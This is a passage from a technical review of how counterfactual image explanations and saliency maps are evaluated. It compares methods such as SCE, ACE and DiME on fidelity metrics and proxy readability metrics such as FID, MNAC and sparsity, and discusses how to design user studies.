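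They also report that SCE has the best non-adversarial rate on five of the six tasks. This holds only if we exclude ACE's perfect score on Square, which is reasonable because ACE flipped only 3.4% of the decisions there.

For the four tasks with a planted or induced correlation, the next table gives the dominant rate and then the gain, again in percent.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
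| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 70.0 / 37.8 | 74.7 / 3.0 | 86.6 / 8.3 | 81.7 / 69.6 |
| Smile with tag, transformer | 100.0 / 16.0 | 87.5 / −0.4 | 91.7 / 0.2 | 100.0 / 30.9 |
| Square | 36.7 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 9.3 | 7.4 / −3.3 | 103.9 / 93.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 12.8 / 7.0 | 2.1 / −3.8 | 64.5 / 16.3 | 64.8 / 22.0 |

The flip rate can be a poor measure of faithfulness. On the tagged faces with ResNet-18, DiME's flip rate is close to SCE's, but retraining the classifier with DiME's counterfactuals eliminated only 3.0% of its errors, compared with 69.6% for SCE's. On Square, DiME flipped almost a third of the decisions, but the background, which the classifier relies on, was never the feature it changed.

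The dominant rate alone seems to be the weakest guide to faithfulness, because an edit can change the right feature while something else causes the flip. FastDiME has the highest dominant rate on the tagged faces with ResNet-18, 86.6%, but few of its flips transferred and its gain was only about 8%.

SCE's lead also shrinks with the transformer. SCE still has the highest gain, but that gain falls from 69.6% to 30.9%, and more than a third of its flips no longer transfer, though Bender and colleagues call its performance fairly stable across models.

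### Does the transfer test favour SCE?

These results may favor SCE for reasons unrelated to fidelity. SCE searches for its edits on a smoothed, distilled surrogate of the classifier, and the non-adversarial rate is then measured on another distilled copy. Two networks trained to imitate the same classifier may resemble each other more than either resembles the original.

Part of the evidence speaks against this. ACE scores higher on plain smiles without any surrogate. The best evidence is in an ablation on Square, where Bender and colleagues removed one part of SCE at a time:

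| Variant of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 32.8 |
| No sparsity | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 68.7 |
| No smoothed surrogate | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No diversity lock | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 89.9 |
| Full SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 93.4 |

Without the diffusion model, SCE still searches on the distilled surrogate, but only 41.4% of its flips transfer, so searching on the surrogate isn't enough to pass the test. The 50% rate in the row without the surrogate means little because only 2% of attempts succeeded.

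Gain is a separate check because its formula doesn't use the distilled copy, and SCE has the highest gain on all four tasks. SCE's counterfactuals are also more varied than other methods', which might help retraining regardless of fidelity. But on Square, removing the diversity lock lowered the gain only from 93.4% to 89.9%, so variety explains little of SCE's lead on that task.

SCE's advantage is probably real on the harder tasks, but some bias could remain, so its exact size is uncertain. To estimate it better, researchers could test every method's flips on networks retrained from the original labels, as Sahatova and colleagues did, and could also let ACE search on SCE's surrogate.

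### Synthetic symbols with known attributes

Planting one feature in a face leaves everything else about the face uncontrolled. Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, object that CelebA's labels describe its pictures incompletely and that some, such as "attractive", are subjective. Missing labels also affect the Label Variation Score, which can't detect changes to unlabelled features.

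The BEx benchmark uses black and white characters instead of photographs. A known list of attributes, including font, rotation and scale, fully describes each picture. The experimenter can make either 6 or 10 of these attributes correlate with the class, at a strength of 0.5 or 0.95. Because the list is complete, the experimenter can check everything an edit changed, including things it shouldn't have.

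BEx also controls for the generator. Every method receives the same latent codes, classifier and generator, and returns edited codes, so a method can't score higher by having a better image model. The methods supplied with the benchmark include DiVE and StylEx, which searches the style space of a GAN. There is also a reference explainer with direct access to the correlated and causal attributes, which indicates what a well-informed method could achieve. However, methods have to work by editing codes, so ACE or DiME would need substantial changes before BEx could test them. The benchmark's images, characters on a plain background, are also much simpler than faces. Even so, Kareem (2026) singles BEx out as a notable exception to the lack of systematic comparisons for images.

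*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations With Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodriguez, 2021) reports that many methods produce trivial counterfactuals, which only remove or exaggerate the attribute the classifier is meant to detect. For example, closing the mouth to change a "smiling" prediction gives a developer no new information about bias. But if the classifier uses only the mouth, this trivial counterfactual is the faithful one. A score that rewards surprising edits therefore measures how useful a counterfactual is for finding bugs, and it can penalise a faithful explanation of a classifier that has no bugs.

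### Working in the classifier's own feature space

Chowdhury and colleagues try to build fidelity into the method rather than test for it afterwards. They argue that explanations made with a separate image encoder reflect how that encoder represents the image, which may differ from how the classifier represents it. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the classifier itself as the encoder, without retraining it.

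In the classifier's last hidden layer, a picture becomes a feature vector $z$, and the logits are linear functions of $z$. The boundary between the original class and the target class is therefore a flat surface, $w^\top z + b = 0$, where $w$ and $b$ are the differences between the two classes' weights and biases. Mirror-CFE treats this surface as a mirror and moves the original vector $z_s$ straight towards its reflection:

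$$z_k = z_s - 2k\,\frac{w^\top z_s + b}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

Suppose the target class's logit starts 2 below the original class's, so that the target's probability is 0.12, considering only these two classes. At $k = 0.5$ the vector lies on the boundary and the probability is 0.5. At $k = 0.6$ the target logit is 0.4 higher and the probability is about 0.60. At $k = 1$ the original odds are reversed and the probability is 0.88. The method can therefore show a gradual transition with a chosen confidence at each point.

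A generator then turns $z_k$ into a picture. Chowdhury and colleagues check the picture's fidelity by passing it back through the classifier and comparing the resulting features and probabilities with the intended ones. This test is stricter than the flip rate because a picture that flips the decision through the wrong features would fail. The test only works for methods that specify the features in advance.

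The flip rates are close to 100% on digits, clothing and blood cells, and nearly all of the flips survive blurring. But Chowdhury and colleagues judged by eye that the earliest flips were adversarial for the blood cells and for two of the three pairs of clothing classes. The edits became meaningful only as $k$ approached 1. The classifier's own feature space therefore doesn't prevent adversarial examples, and the blur test didn't detect these.

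Mirror-CFE still uses a generator. Many different pictures can share the same feature vector, and the generator, a network trained to produce realistic images, determines which one appears. For larger pictures, the vector alone gave blurry results, so the generator also receives details from the classifier's earlier layers.

### What the generator contributes

When a method uses a generative model, the visible change in a counterfactual may come from the generator rather than the classifier. For the CelebA blond-hair classifier, SCE produced some counterfactuals with darker hair and others with altered male or female features, such as an added beard. Bender and colleagues take the second kind as evidence that the classifier uses gender as a shortcut. They may well be right, since most blond people in CelebA are women. But a diffusion model trained on the same faces would learn the same association.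 The classifier might respond only to a slight darkening of the hair, and the diffusion model might add the beard because it associates beards with darker hair.

The generator can also prevent a counterfactual from showing a feature the classifier uses. If it was trained only on faces with the copyright tag, it may be unable to remove the tag, and the counterfactual will show some other change instead.

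This objection applies more strongly to some methods than to others. The robust second classifier in DVCE, from *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022), can supply part of the change, and so can the text-to-image model in TIME, from *Text to Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, 2024). CounterFlow, by Sevellec and colleagues, matches similar pictures in the latent space of a separately trained autoencoder, so the autoencoder influences which features the edit preserves. Goldwasser and Hooker liken their method to an adversarial attack on a picture's low-dimensional representation. On that description, the classifier determines how far the edit moves along each of the directions set by the generator.

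The danger is greatest when the edit changes many things at once. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2025), which introduced RCSB, argues that such edits don't allow definite conclusions and encourage confirmation bias, because people can pick out the change they expected. Confining the edit to one region leaves fewer changes to choose from, but a generator can still add something irrelevant there.

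Several checks can separate the classifier's contribution to an edit from the generator's. One that takes little compute is to repeat the process with the same random noise but without the classifier's guidance. Any changes that still appear come from the generator. Another is to undo the edit piece by piece. If restoring the original chin leaves the decision at "not blond", while restoring the original hair reverses it, the added beard did not affect the decision. This check has the same weakness as COUT, because it also tests the classifier on patchwork images.

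The most direct check is to keep the generator but replace the classifier with one that has random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. The edits should then lose their meaning. If the method still produces tidy changes to hair or mouths, those changes can't come from anything the classifier learned. A random network may give almost every picture the same label, so the experimenter should compare the edits themselves rather than wait for the label to change. The main results of Khorram and Li, Hvilshøj and colleagues, Chowdhury and colleagues, and Bender and colleagues all concern trained classifiers, so they don't provide this control. Bender and colleagues came closest by using the same collection of faces for a smile classifier and a hair classifier. The edits differed between the two, which shows that the classifier has some influence, but not how much of each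 edit it accounts for.

A planted feature would make the check more precise. The experimenter could train one classifier on faces where the copyright tag correlates with smiling and another on faces where the tag appears at random, then confirm that only the first classifier uses the tag. The experimenter would then apply the same method to both, using the same diffusion model, trained on faces with and without the tag. A faithful method should change the tag only for the first classifier. If it changes the tag for both, the generator is causing the change.

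## Measuring readability without human participants

A counterfactual can pass every fidelity test without helping a reader learn anything. To learn from the edited photograph of the smiling woman, a reader needs it to look like a real face, be recognisably the same woman, and differ from the original in few enough ways to name. Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so most papers report proxy metrics, which are scores that a computer calculates in place of human judgement. A method can improve many of these scores by editing the image less, even if the edit becomes too small to see.

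### FID and split FID

The usual measure of realism is FID, which compares whole sets of pictures. A pretrained network called Inception turns each picture into a list of features. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those features in the real pictures ($r$) and in the counterfactuals ($c$):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_c\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_c - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_c)^{1/2}\big)$$

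With a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 across the real pictures, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 across the counterfactuals, FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

FID usually compares counterfactuals with the same photographs that the method edited, so a method that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect score of 0. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), which introduced LDCE, describes a strong bias towards methods that barely alter the pixels. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), which introduced ACE, proposes split FID to reduce this bias. Split FID divides the photographs into two sets, compares counterfactuals made from one set with the untouched photographs in the other, and averages the result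 over ten repetitions.

The correction can change a comparison a lot. These are scores that Guo and colleagues collected for the "age" label on CelebA-HQ, where lower is better:

| Method | FID | Split FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.7 | 27.8 |
| ACE, $\ell_2$ version | 16.4 | 28.2 |
| RCSB | 4.92 | 27.3 |
| MaskDiME | 4.43 | 19.4 |

RCSB scores almost four times better than DiME on ordinary FID, but the two score nearly the same on split FID. RCSB regenerates only one region of each image and copies the rest, so most of its apparent advantage probably came from comparing photographs with partial copies of themselves. MaskDiME also copies most of its pixels, but it keeps a clear lead on split FID.

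Split FID still doesn't penalise a method that leaves photographs unedited. Such a method's score would be the distance between two random sets of real photographs, which is about the best score a realistic method can achieve. That distance would be a useful baseline to publish beside the results.

FID also depends on how many pictures go into it and which ones. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which introduced DiME, calculates FID only on successful counterfactuals. It found that the older method DiVE succeeded on 44.6% of "smile" pictures. A longer search raised this to 92.0%, but FID worsened from 29.4 to 36.8. The original score left out more than half of the pictures, presumably the harder ones.

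FID can miss adversarial edits. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) found that a diffusion method could produce adversarial examples that did not show the target class, and that FID stayed low when edits were small. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) therefore also calculates FID with a robust network instead of the standard one. This should penalise edits that exploit patterns only an ordinary network responds to.

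### Class autoencoders and Moran's I

A realistic face isn't necessarily a realistic example of the target class. IM1 tests for this with autoencoders, which reconstruct pictures best when they resemble the training data. The tester trains one autoencoder on the original class $y$ and another on the target class $y'$, then compares how well they reconstruct the counterfactual $x'$:

$$\mathrm{IM1} = \frac{\|x' - \mathrm{AE}_{y'}(x')\|^2}{\|x' - \mathrm{AE}_{y}(x')\|^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathrm{IM2} = \frac{\|\mathrm{AE}_{y'}(x') - \mathrm{AE}(x')\|^2}{\|x'\|_1 + \epsilon}$$

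The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the errors are 4 for the target class and 8 for the original class, IM1 is about 0.5, so the picture fits the target class better. IM2 compares the target-class reconstruction with the reconstruction from an autoencoder trained on all classes, and lower values are again better.

Both scores depend on more than the quality of the edit. Hvilshøj and colleagues point out that some classes are easier to reconstruct than others, which skews IM1. In one of their examples, an almost entirely black image got a better IM2 score than a legible 8, presumably because it had little to reconstruct. The pixel range also matters, as it does for the oracle score. Rescaling the same counterfactuals raised IM2 from 0.0017 to 0.0147 for one method and from 0.0053 to 0.0194 for another. The first method is better on either scale, but comparing its score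 on the second scale with the other method's score on the first would reverse the ranking.

Moran's I, a statistic from geography, needs no trained model. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, in *Does Target Class Matter?*, use it to measure whether neighbouring pixels have similar values:

$$I = \frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}(x_i - \bar x)(x_j - \bar x)}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $\bar x$ is their mean value, $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixels $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. The index is 0.33 for a row of four pixels with values 1, 1, 0, 0 and −1 for the alternating row 1, 0, 1, 0.

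In one of Kareem and colleagues' examples, the original picture is a 7 with an index of 0.723 and the target class is 3. Three methods produced counterfactuals that scored between 0.685 and 0.728, while a fourth method's scored 0.451, mainly because of a checkerboard pattern in one corner. The index is good at detecting this kind of damage, but it doesn't measure whether a picture looks like a digit, and blurring a picture would normally raise it. Kareem and colleagues also scored methods by how much the index changed from the original picture. On digits, the method with the smallest edits scored best, and they suspect this was only because its pictures stayed close to the originals. They found almost no correlation between the plausibility metrics they compared, so a good score on one is little help in predicting the others.

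### Closeness to the original

The simplest measures of closeness add up pixel differences. L1 is the sum of the absolute differences, and L2 is the square root of the sum of the squares. Neither takes account of what changed in the image. Hvilshøj and colleagues show two attempts to turn a 7 into a 9, one that still looks like a 7 and one that looks like a 9. The one that still looks like a 7 scores about ten times better on the sum of L1 and L2.

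LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes the original image and its counterfactual through a pretrained network and compares the activations patch by patch. It matches human judgments of similarity better than pixel differences do, but it adds another network that nobody can fully interpret. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) counts an edit as successful only if it changes the classifier's decision and stays within a set distance of the original, and excludes LPIPS from this criterion because it is a black box.

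Many papers that test on faces report verification accuracy. A face recognition network encodes the original picture and the counterfactual, and the pair counts as the same person if the cosine similarity of the two codes is above 0.5. Most recent methods score close to 100%, so the measure hardly separates them. Jeanneret and colleagues removed the threshold and averaged the similarities, a score they call Face Similarity. On CelebA smiles, DiME and ACE scored 98.3% and 99.9% on verification accuracy, but 0.73 and 0.87 on Face Similarity.

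For other pictures, Jeanneret and colleagues use SimSiam, a network that learns without labels to give altered versions of the same picture similar codes. With $r$ and $r'$ as the codes of the original and the counterfactual, the similarity is

$$S^3 = \frac{r \cdot r'}{\|r\|\,\|r'\|}$$

SimSiam is trained to ignore some changes of colour and framing, so the score may understate the change when an edit turns a red pepper green. The score also has a narrow range. On CelebA-HQ smiles, DiME scored 0.940 and ACE 0.988, while random pairs of faces scored 0.434.

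Jeanneret and colleagues confirmed that Face Similarity and SimSiam similarity rank random pairs, DiME, ACE and unfinished ACE edits in the same order. Agreement on four items is modest evidence. The order also gives reason for caution, because the unfinished edits ranked first on both measures even though the researchers explain that these edits can contain artefacts that the final step removes.

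### Better scores for smaller edits

Hvilshøj and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about the metrics themselves. They applied the same metrics to Wachter and colleagues' pixel search, a search guided by an autoencoder, and a method based on an invertible generator. The data were digits with planted corner pixels (FakeMNIST), ordinary digits and CelebA-HQ faces. Lower is better in every column, and FID here uses features from a small classifier instead of Inception.

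| Data and method | L1 + L2 | IM1 | 100 × IM2 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pixels, pixel search | 11.6 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 252.5 |
| Planted pixels, autoencoder-guided | 47.4 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 310.0 |
| Planted pixels, invertible generator | 6.8 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| Digits, pixel search | 16.1 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.2 |
| Digits, autoencoder-guided | 42.8 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.4 |
| Digits, invertible generator | 99.2 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.7 |
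| Faces, pixel search | 147.0 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.6 |
| Faces, autoencoder-guided | 344.0 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.1 |
| Faces, invertible generator | 684.3 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.4 |

On images with planted pixels, the correct edit is known and small, and the method that makes it scores best on every metric. On ordinary digits, the pixel search scores best on both pixel distance and FID, although Hvilshøj and colleagues found its target digits harder to recognise. On faces, the generator has the best FID, but IM1 and IM2 are almost the same for all three methods and slightly better for the pixel search. The IM1 and IM2 scores are probably close because faces from the two classes are so alike that either autoencoder can reconstruct them.

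Outside the planted-pixel task, the researchers judged the quality of counterfactuals by eye, without a participant study. The results are still strong evidence that a metric can work on a simple task and fail on a harder one. Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting a realism score such as FID together with their Label Variation Score, which measures changes in labelled attributes.

Later comparisons show the same bias towards small edits. Chowdhury and colleagues found that L1, LPIPS and FID ranked methods similarly, and that REVISE and CEM scored best even though they sometimes found no counterfactual. Methods with high flip rates tended to have worse distance scores. Good scores on all three metrics may therefore count as only one piece of evidence that a method changed the image little.

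A counterfactual explanation has to change the image, so the best LPIPS distance between the edited image and the original is above zero. The best FID is also above zero when the edited images are compared with the original photographs. A lower score is therefore not always better, and nobody knows in advance which score is best for a given classifier and picture.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals. These came from tabular data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, not from images. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and using more metrics did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations. It may therefore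 have missed moderate ones, but it should have detected any metric that matched human ratings closely enough to replace them.

### Counting changed attributes

Readers of a counterfactual care about changes they can name, such as a closed mouth or darker hair. The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) is meant to count these changes. A separate network, trained to detect CelebA's 40 attributes, classifies the original and the counterfactual, and MNAC is the average number of attributes on which its predictions differ. For smile counterfactuals on CelebA, MNAC is 3.72 for DiME, 2.78 for MaskDiME and 1.71 for FiRe.

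The detector learns from the same face dataset as many of the classifiers under test, so it can learn the same correlations. If it has learned to infer high cheekbones partly from a smile, closing the mouth may change its answers for both smiling and high cheekbones, even if the cheeks stay the same. Because it answers only yes or no, it also misses a large change that stops just short of its threshold and counts a tiny one that crosses it.

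*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* argues that MNAC can penalize a method for revealing more of the features a classifier uses. If the classifier relies on several features that correlate with smiling, a method that reveals all of them changes many attributes and gets a poor MNAC score, while one that only edits the mouth gets a good score.

The paper therefore proposes the correlation difference:

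$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_a \big|c_{qa} - c^M_{qa}\big|$$

Here $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between the target attribute $q$ and another attribute $a$ in the dataset's labels, and $c^M_{qa}$ is the correlation between the changes that method $M$ makes to those two attributes. If smiling and high cheekbones have a correlation of 0.6 in the labels but only 0.2 in the edits, that pair adds 0.4 to the score. A lower score is better. DiME clearly beat DiVE on MNAC (3.72 against 4.63), but only narrowly on correlation difference (2.30 against 2.36).

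The correlation difference compares the edits with the dataset, not with the classifier, so it can penalize faithful explanations. If a classifier has learned to use only the mouth, a faithful method should change only the mouth, and the missing correlations will worsen its score. The metric also still depends on the attribute detector. The correlation difference and MNAC often rank methods differently. On CelebA smiles, RCSB changes fewer attributes than the $\ell_2$ version of ACE (2.24 against 2.77) but has a much worse correlation difference (2.78 against 1.56). Neither score alone shows which method's explanations are easier to read.

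### The latent sparsity score

Bender and colleagues measure how far an edit concentrates on one attribute. They encode the original and the counterfactual as lists of meaningful quantities, such as a detector's 40 attribute logits for faces, and subtract one list from the other to get a vector $\Delta$. The score is

$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)}$$

where the average leaves out the largest entry. Suppose the four entries are for smiling, lipstick, age and hair colour. An edit with changes of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) scores 1 − 0.1/0.9 = 0.89. A viewer would see the mouth close on an otherwise familiar face and could name the change at once. An edit with changes of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) scores 1 − 0.3/0.4 = 0.25. The viewer would see a face that looks slightly different all over and would struggle to say what had happened.

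The overall size of the edit does not affect the score, so changes of (0.009, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) also score 0.89, although a viewer would probably see nothing. The score also depends on how the list divides the face into attributes. If the entries were smiling, open mouth, high cheekbones and hair colour, closing the mouth might give (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1), which scores only 0.41 although a viewer would see a single change.

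Papers use the name "sparsity" for different metrics. Chowdhury and colleagues use it for LPIPS, and *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* uses it for COUT, which depends on the classifier's probabilities.

### Diversity scores

A reader may need several counterfactuals to understand one decision, so some papers also measure how much they differ. The common score is the average LPIPS distance between the results of five runs with different random noise. DiME scored 0.2139 and MaskDiME 0.0395, partly because DiME also changes the background. Such changes raise the score but don't help the reader understand the classifier.

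ACE's scores also appear to depend on whether the method restores the unedited parts of the picture. Jeanneret and colleagues measured 0.110 with this step turned off to make the comparison with DiME fair, while Guo and colleagues report 0.0174, presumably with it on. Unsuccessful edits can add to the score too, because the original DiME test included them.

Bender and colleagues instead compare the attribute changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ of two counterfactuals made from the same picture:

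$$\text{Diversity} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_1 \cdot \Delta_2}{\|\Delta_1\|\,\|\Delta_2\|}$$

The diversity score is 1 if one edit only darkens the hair and the other only adds a beard. It is 0 if both darken the hair, even if they change the background differently, because the list of attributes doesn't cover the background. The next table gives sparsity and then diversity, in percent, for the six tasks on which Bender and colleagues also measured flip rates.

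| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 78.9 / 19.2 | 73.0 / 42.4 | 70.7 / 38.8 | 76.3 / 72.9 |
| Blond hair | 75.8 / 46.6 | 72.3 / 51.9 | 72.2 / 39.2 | 79.3 / 75.5 |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 29.3 / 1.8 | 4.3 / 0.0 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 72.5 / 30.9 |
| Smile with tag, transformer | 64.8 / 0.5 | 5.2 / 0.0 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 95.1 / 22.7 |
| Square | 99.5 / 0.0 | 92.0 / 0.4 | 87.9 / 1.6 | 95.4 / 95.5 |
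| Camelyon17 | 55.0 / 18.6 | 45.9 / 8.3 | 55.2 / 8.2 | 58.0 / 33.6 |

SCE has the highest diversity on every task, as we would expect from a method that forbids repeated changes. DiME, which did well by LPIPS, scores 0.0 on both tasks with the planted tag. ACE has the highest sparsity in the table, 99.5% on Square, but it changed only 3.4% of the decisions on that task. In SCE's ablation, the variant without the smoothed surrogate reached 100% sparsity, with a flip rate of 2%.

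### How small should an edit be?

Most of these metrics are based on the assumption that a smaller edit is a better explanation. This is reasonable because any unnecessary change may mislead the reader about what the classifier uses. Zeng and colleagues therefore stop at the earliest sufficient edit. On CelebA-HQ smiles, early stopping improved split FID from 22.9 to 17.9 and MNAC from 1.42 to 1.22, but weakened the classifier's response.

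Bender and colleagues object that the smallest edit may be a "faint combination of unrelated pixels", and they prefer a single clear change in a meaningful feature. A small linear example shows how minimizing the edit can conflict with limiting it to one feature. Suppose the "smiling" logit has to fall by 1, and that it depends on the mouth with a weight of 0.6 and on the cheeks, eyes and lipstick with a weight of 0.5 each. The smallest edit by L2 changes the mouth by 0.54 and each of the other three features by 0.45, and its length is 0.95. Changing only the mouth takes an edit of length 1.67, but its sparsity score is 1, compared with 0.17 for the four-feature edit.

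Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to measure size. By L1, the mouth edit is smaller than the mixture (1.67 versus 1.89). Jeanneret and colleagues saw a similar difference in ACE, where an L1 penalty gave more local edits than an L2 penalty. But they applied the penalty to pixels, and an edit that changes few pixels can still change many features.

The rest of the disagreement is about what the explanation is for. A single clear edit is easier to read than a mixture but can be less complete. In the linear example, the mixture correctly shows that the classifier gives the four features almost equal weight, while the mouth edit might convince a reader that only the mouth matters. Several clear edits, one per feature, would correct that impression, which is a strong argument for combining Bender and colleagues' preference for clear edits with their demand for diversity.

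Deepfake detectors are a harder case because they often rely on fine traces that people can't perceive, so the smallest faithful edit may be invisible (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2026). *Counter-DECEIVR* requires edits to be perceptible as well as minimal, treats the right size as dependent on the case, and provides a setting to control it. Metrics that assume smaller edits are better can't settle the dispute over edit size, which depends partly on what people can read and on evidence such as how they edit images themselves.

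### Sparseness and complexity of heatmaps

Proxy metrics for saliency maps are simpler, because a heatmap is already a list of scores. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) mentions compactness, conciseness and complexity among the qualities that researchers look for. A common measure of complexity divides the absolute score of each pixel or region by the total to get a share $p_i$, then calculates the entropy:

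$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is lower when the map concentrates on fewer regions. For four regions with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If each has a share of 0.25, it is 1.39, the maximum for four regions.

Researchers commonly measure sparseness with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every region has the same score and approaches 1 when one region out of many has all of the score. The two maps in the example have Gini indices of 0.45 and 0.

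Both measures ignore where the scores are in the image. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a heatmap with a neat bright patch over the mouth would make it unreadable but leave both measures unchanged, whereas Moran's I would change. A map with a single bright pixel gets a perfect result on both measures, whether or not that pixel matters to the classifier. A smooth Grad-CAM map spreads its scores over many pixels, so it can rate as complex even when a reader sees at once that it marks the mouth.

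## Measuring readability with human participants

Proxy metrics can't establish whether a saliency map or counterfactual image helps people understand a classifier. Testing this requires giving participants a task they can fail and comparing their results with those of a group that does the same task without the explanation. Researchers have run such experiments with both kinds of explanation, and the results depend heavily on the task.

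### What a task can measure

In a prediction task, participants study pictures together with the classifier's answers and explanations, then predict its answers for new pictures. Someone who has realised that the smile classifier relies on the copyright tag should predict "smiling" for a serious face with a tag. This is a demanding test of understanding, but participants can sometimes predict correctly without understanding the classifier. An accurate classifier usually gives the true label, so participants can score well by labelling the pictures themselves. Colin and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified pictures in two of their three experiments. Participants can also infer the classifier's answer from an explanation shown during the test. If they see a counterfactual with a closed mouth, for example, they can infer that the classifier labelled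 the original "smiling". Colin and colleagues avoided this by showing explanations only during training.

In a bias-discovery task, participants say which features they think the classifier uses. This is easier for lay people than a prediction task and is still about the classifier, but the experimenter has to know which features it actually uses. The questions also suggest features to participants, so someone who answers "yes" to "Does the tag matter?" might never have thought of the tag otherwise.

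A teaching task uses explanations to train people to do the same classification as the model, such as telling two bird species apart. Success shows that the explanations point to real differences between the species, but the classifier may not rely on those differences. For example, if a classifier recognised seabirds by the water behind them, a faithful explanation would teach people little about the birds themselves.

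Ratings are the quickest measure to collect but the hardest to interpret. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw a photograph with its correct label and picked the heatmaps they thought gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. But participants can't see which pixels the classifier used, so they may prefer a map just because it outlines the object. The same people also had to name an object from only the highlighted part of a picture, with every method revealing the same amount. This task objectively tests whether the highlighted region contains something recognisable, but not whether the classifier needed it.

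Trust ratings are also hard to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the classifier is trustworthy. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps on whether they gave enough information and whether they inspired trust in the classification. The three maps for each picture came from three differently trained networks, so the ratings compare classifiers as much as explanations. Asking participants whether a classifier is fit for use can also mislead. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies approved a model for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

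Bender and colleagues' gain score avoids the difficulties of testing with human participants by using a simulated user, but it doesn't account for people misreading an edit.

### Controls and safeguards

People can learn a lot about a classifier from seeing pictures next to its answers. An experiment that compares two explanation methods can show which is better, but showing that either one helps requires a control group that sees no explanation, or only the classifier's outputs. Colin and colleagues added a second control, a map of generally eye-catching regions computed without the classifier. If that map helped as much as a real explanation map, the benefit would come from looking at the pictures more carefully.

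Most of the better studies use a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one kind of explanation. Showing every participant every kind requires fewer people, but what they learn from the first explanation can affect their answers on the second. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, asked the same people whether they trusted a husky-and-wolf classifier before and after showing them explanations of its predictions. Part of any change in their answers could have come from seeing the same pictures twice.

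Comprehension checks remove people who have misunderstood the task. Sixt and colleagues required participants to watch three tutorial videos and pass a quiz after each, and excluded anyone who failed the same quiz twice. They also paid a bonus of £0.40 for each correct answer.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, statistical tests and exclusion rules before collecting data. It matters because a study usually allows many comparisons. Five features and two explanation methods allow ten tests against the control group. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

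Small samples are the most common weakness. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations included any user evaluation, and only about 7% tested competing methods. They also describe an experiment that split 20 experts across ten conditions, so the favourable result for one method came from two people who each judged five pictures.

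### Two4Two and the plain grid

Sixt and colleagues ran the most careful test of counterfactual images, on a bias-discovery task. They built an image generator, Two4Two, which draws two abstract animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. One pair of legs is shifted along the spine, inwards for a Peeky and outwards for a Stretchy. The animals can also vary in colour, block shape, posture and background. They are new to every participant, so everyone starts with equal knowledge, and participants can become experts in minutes.

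The leg positions of the two animals overlap slightly, and within the overlap they don't identify the class. Sixt and colleagues made colour informative there, with Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so that using colour would help the classifier. Block shape also correlated with the class, but only where leg position already identified it. Background and posture were random.

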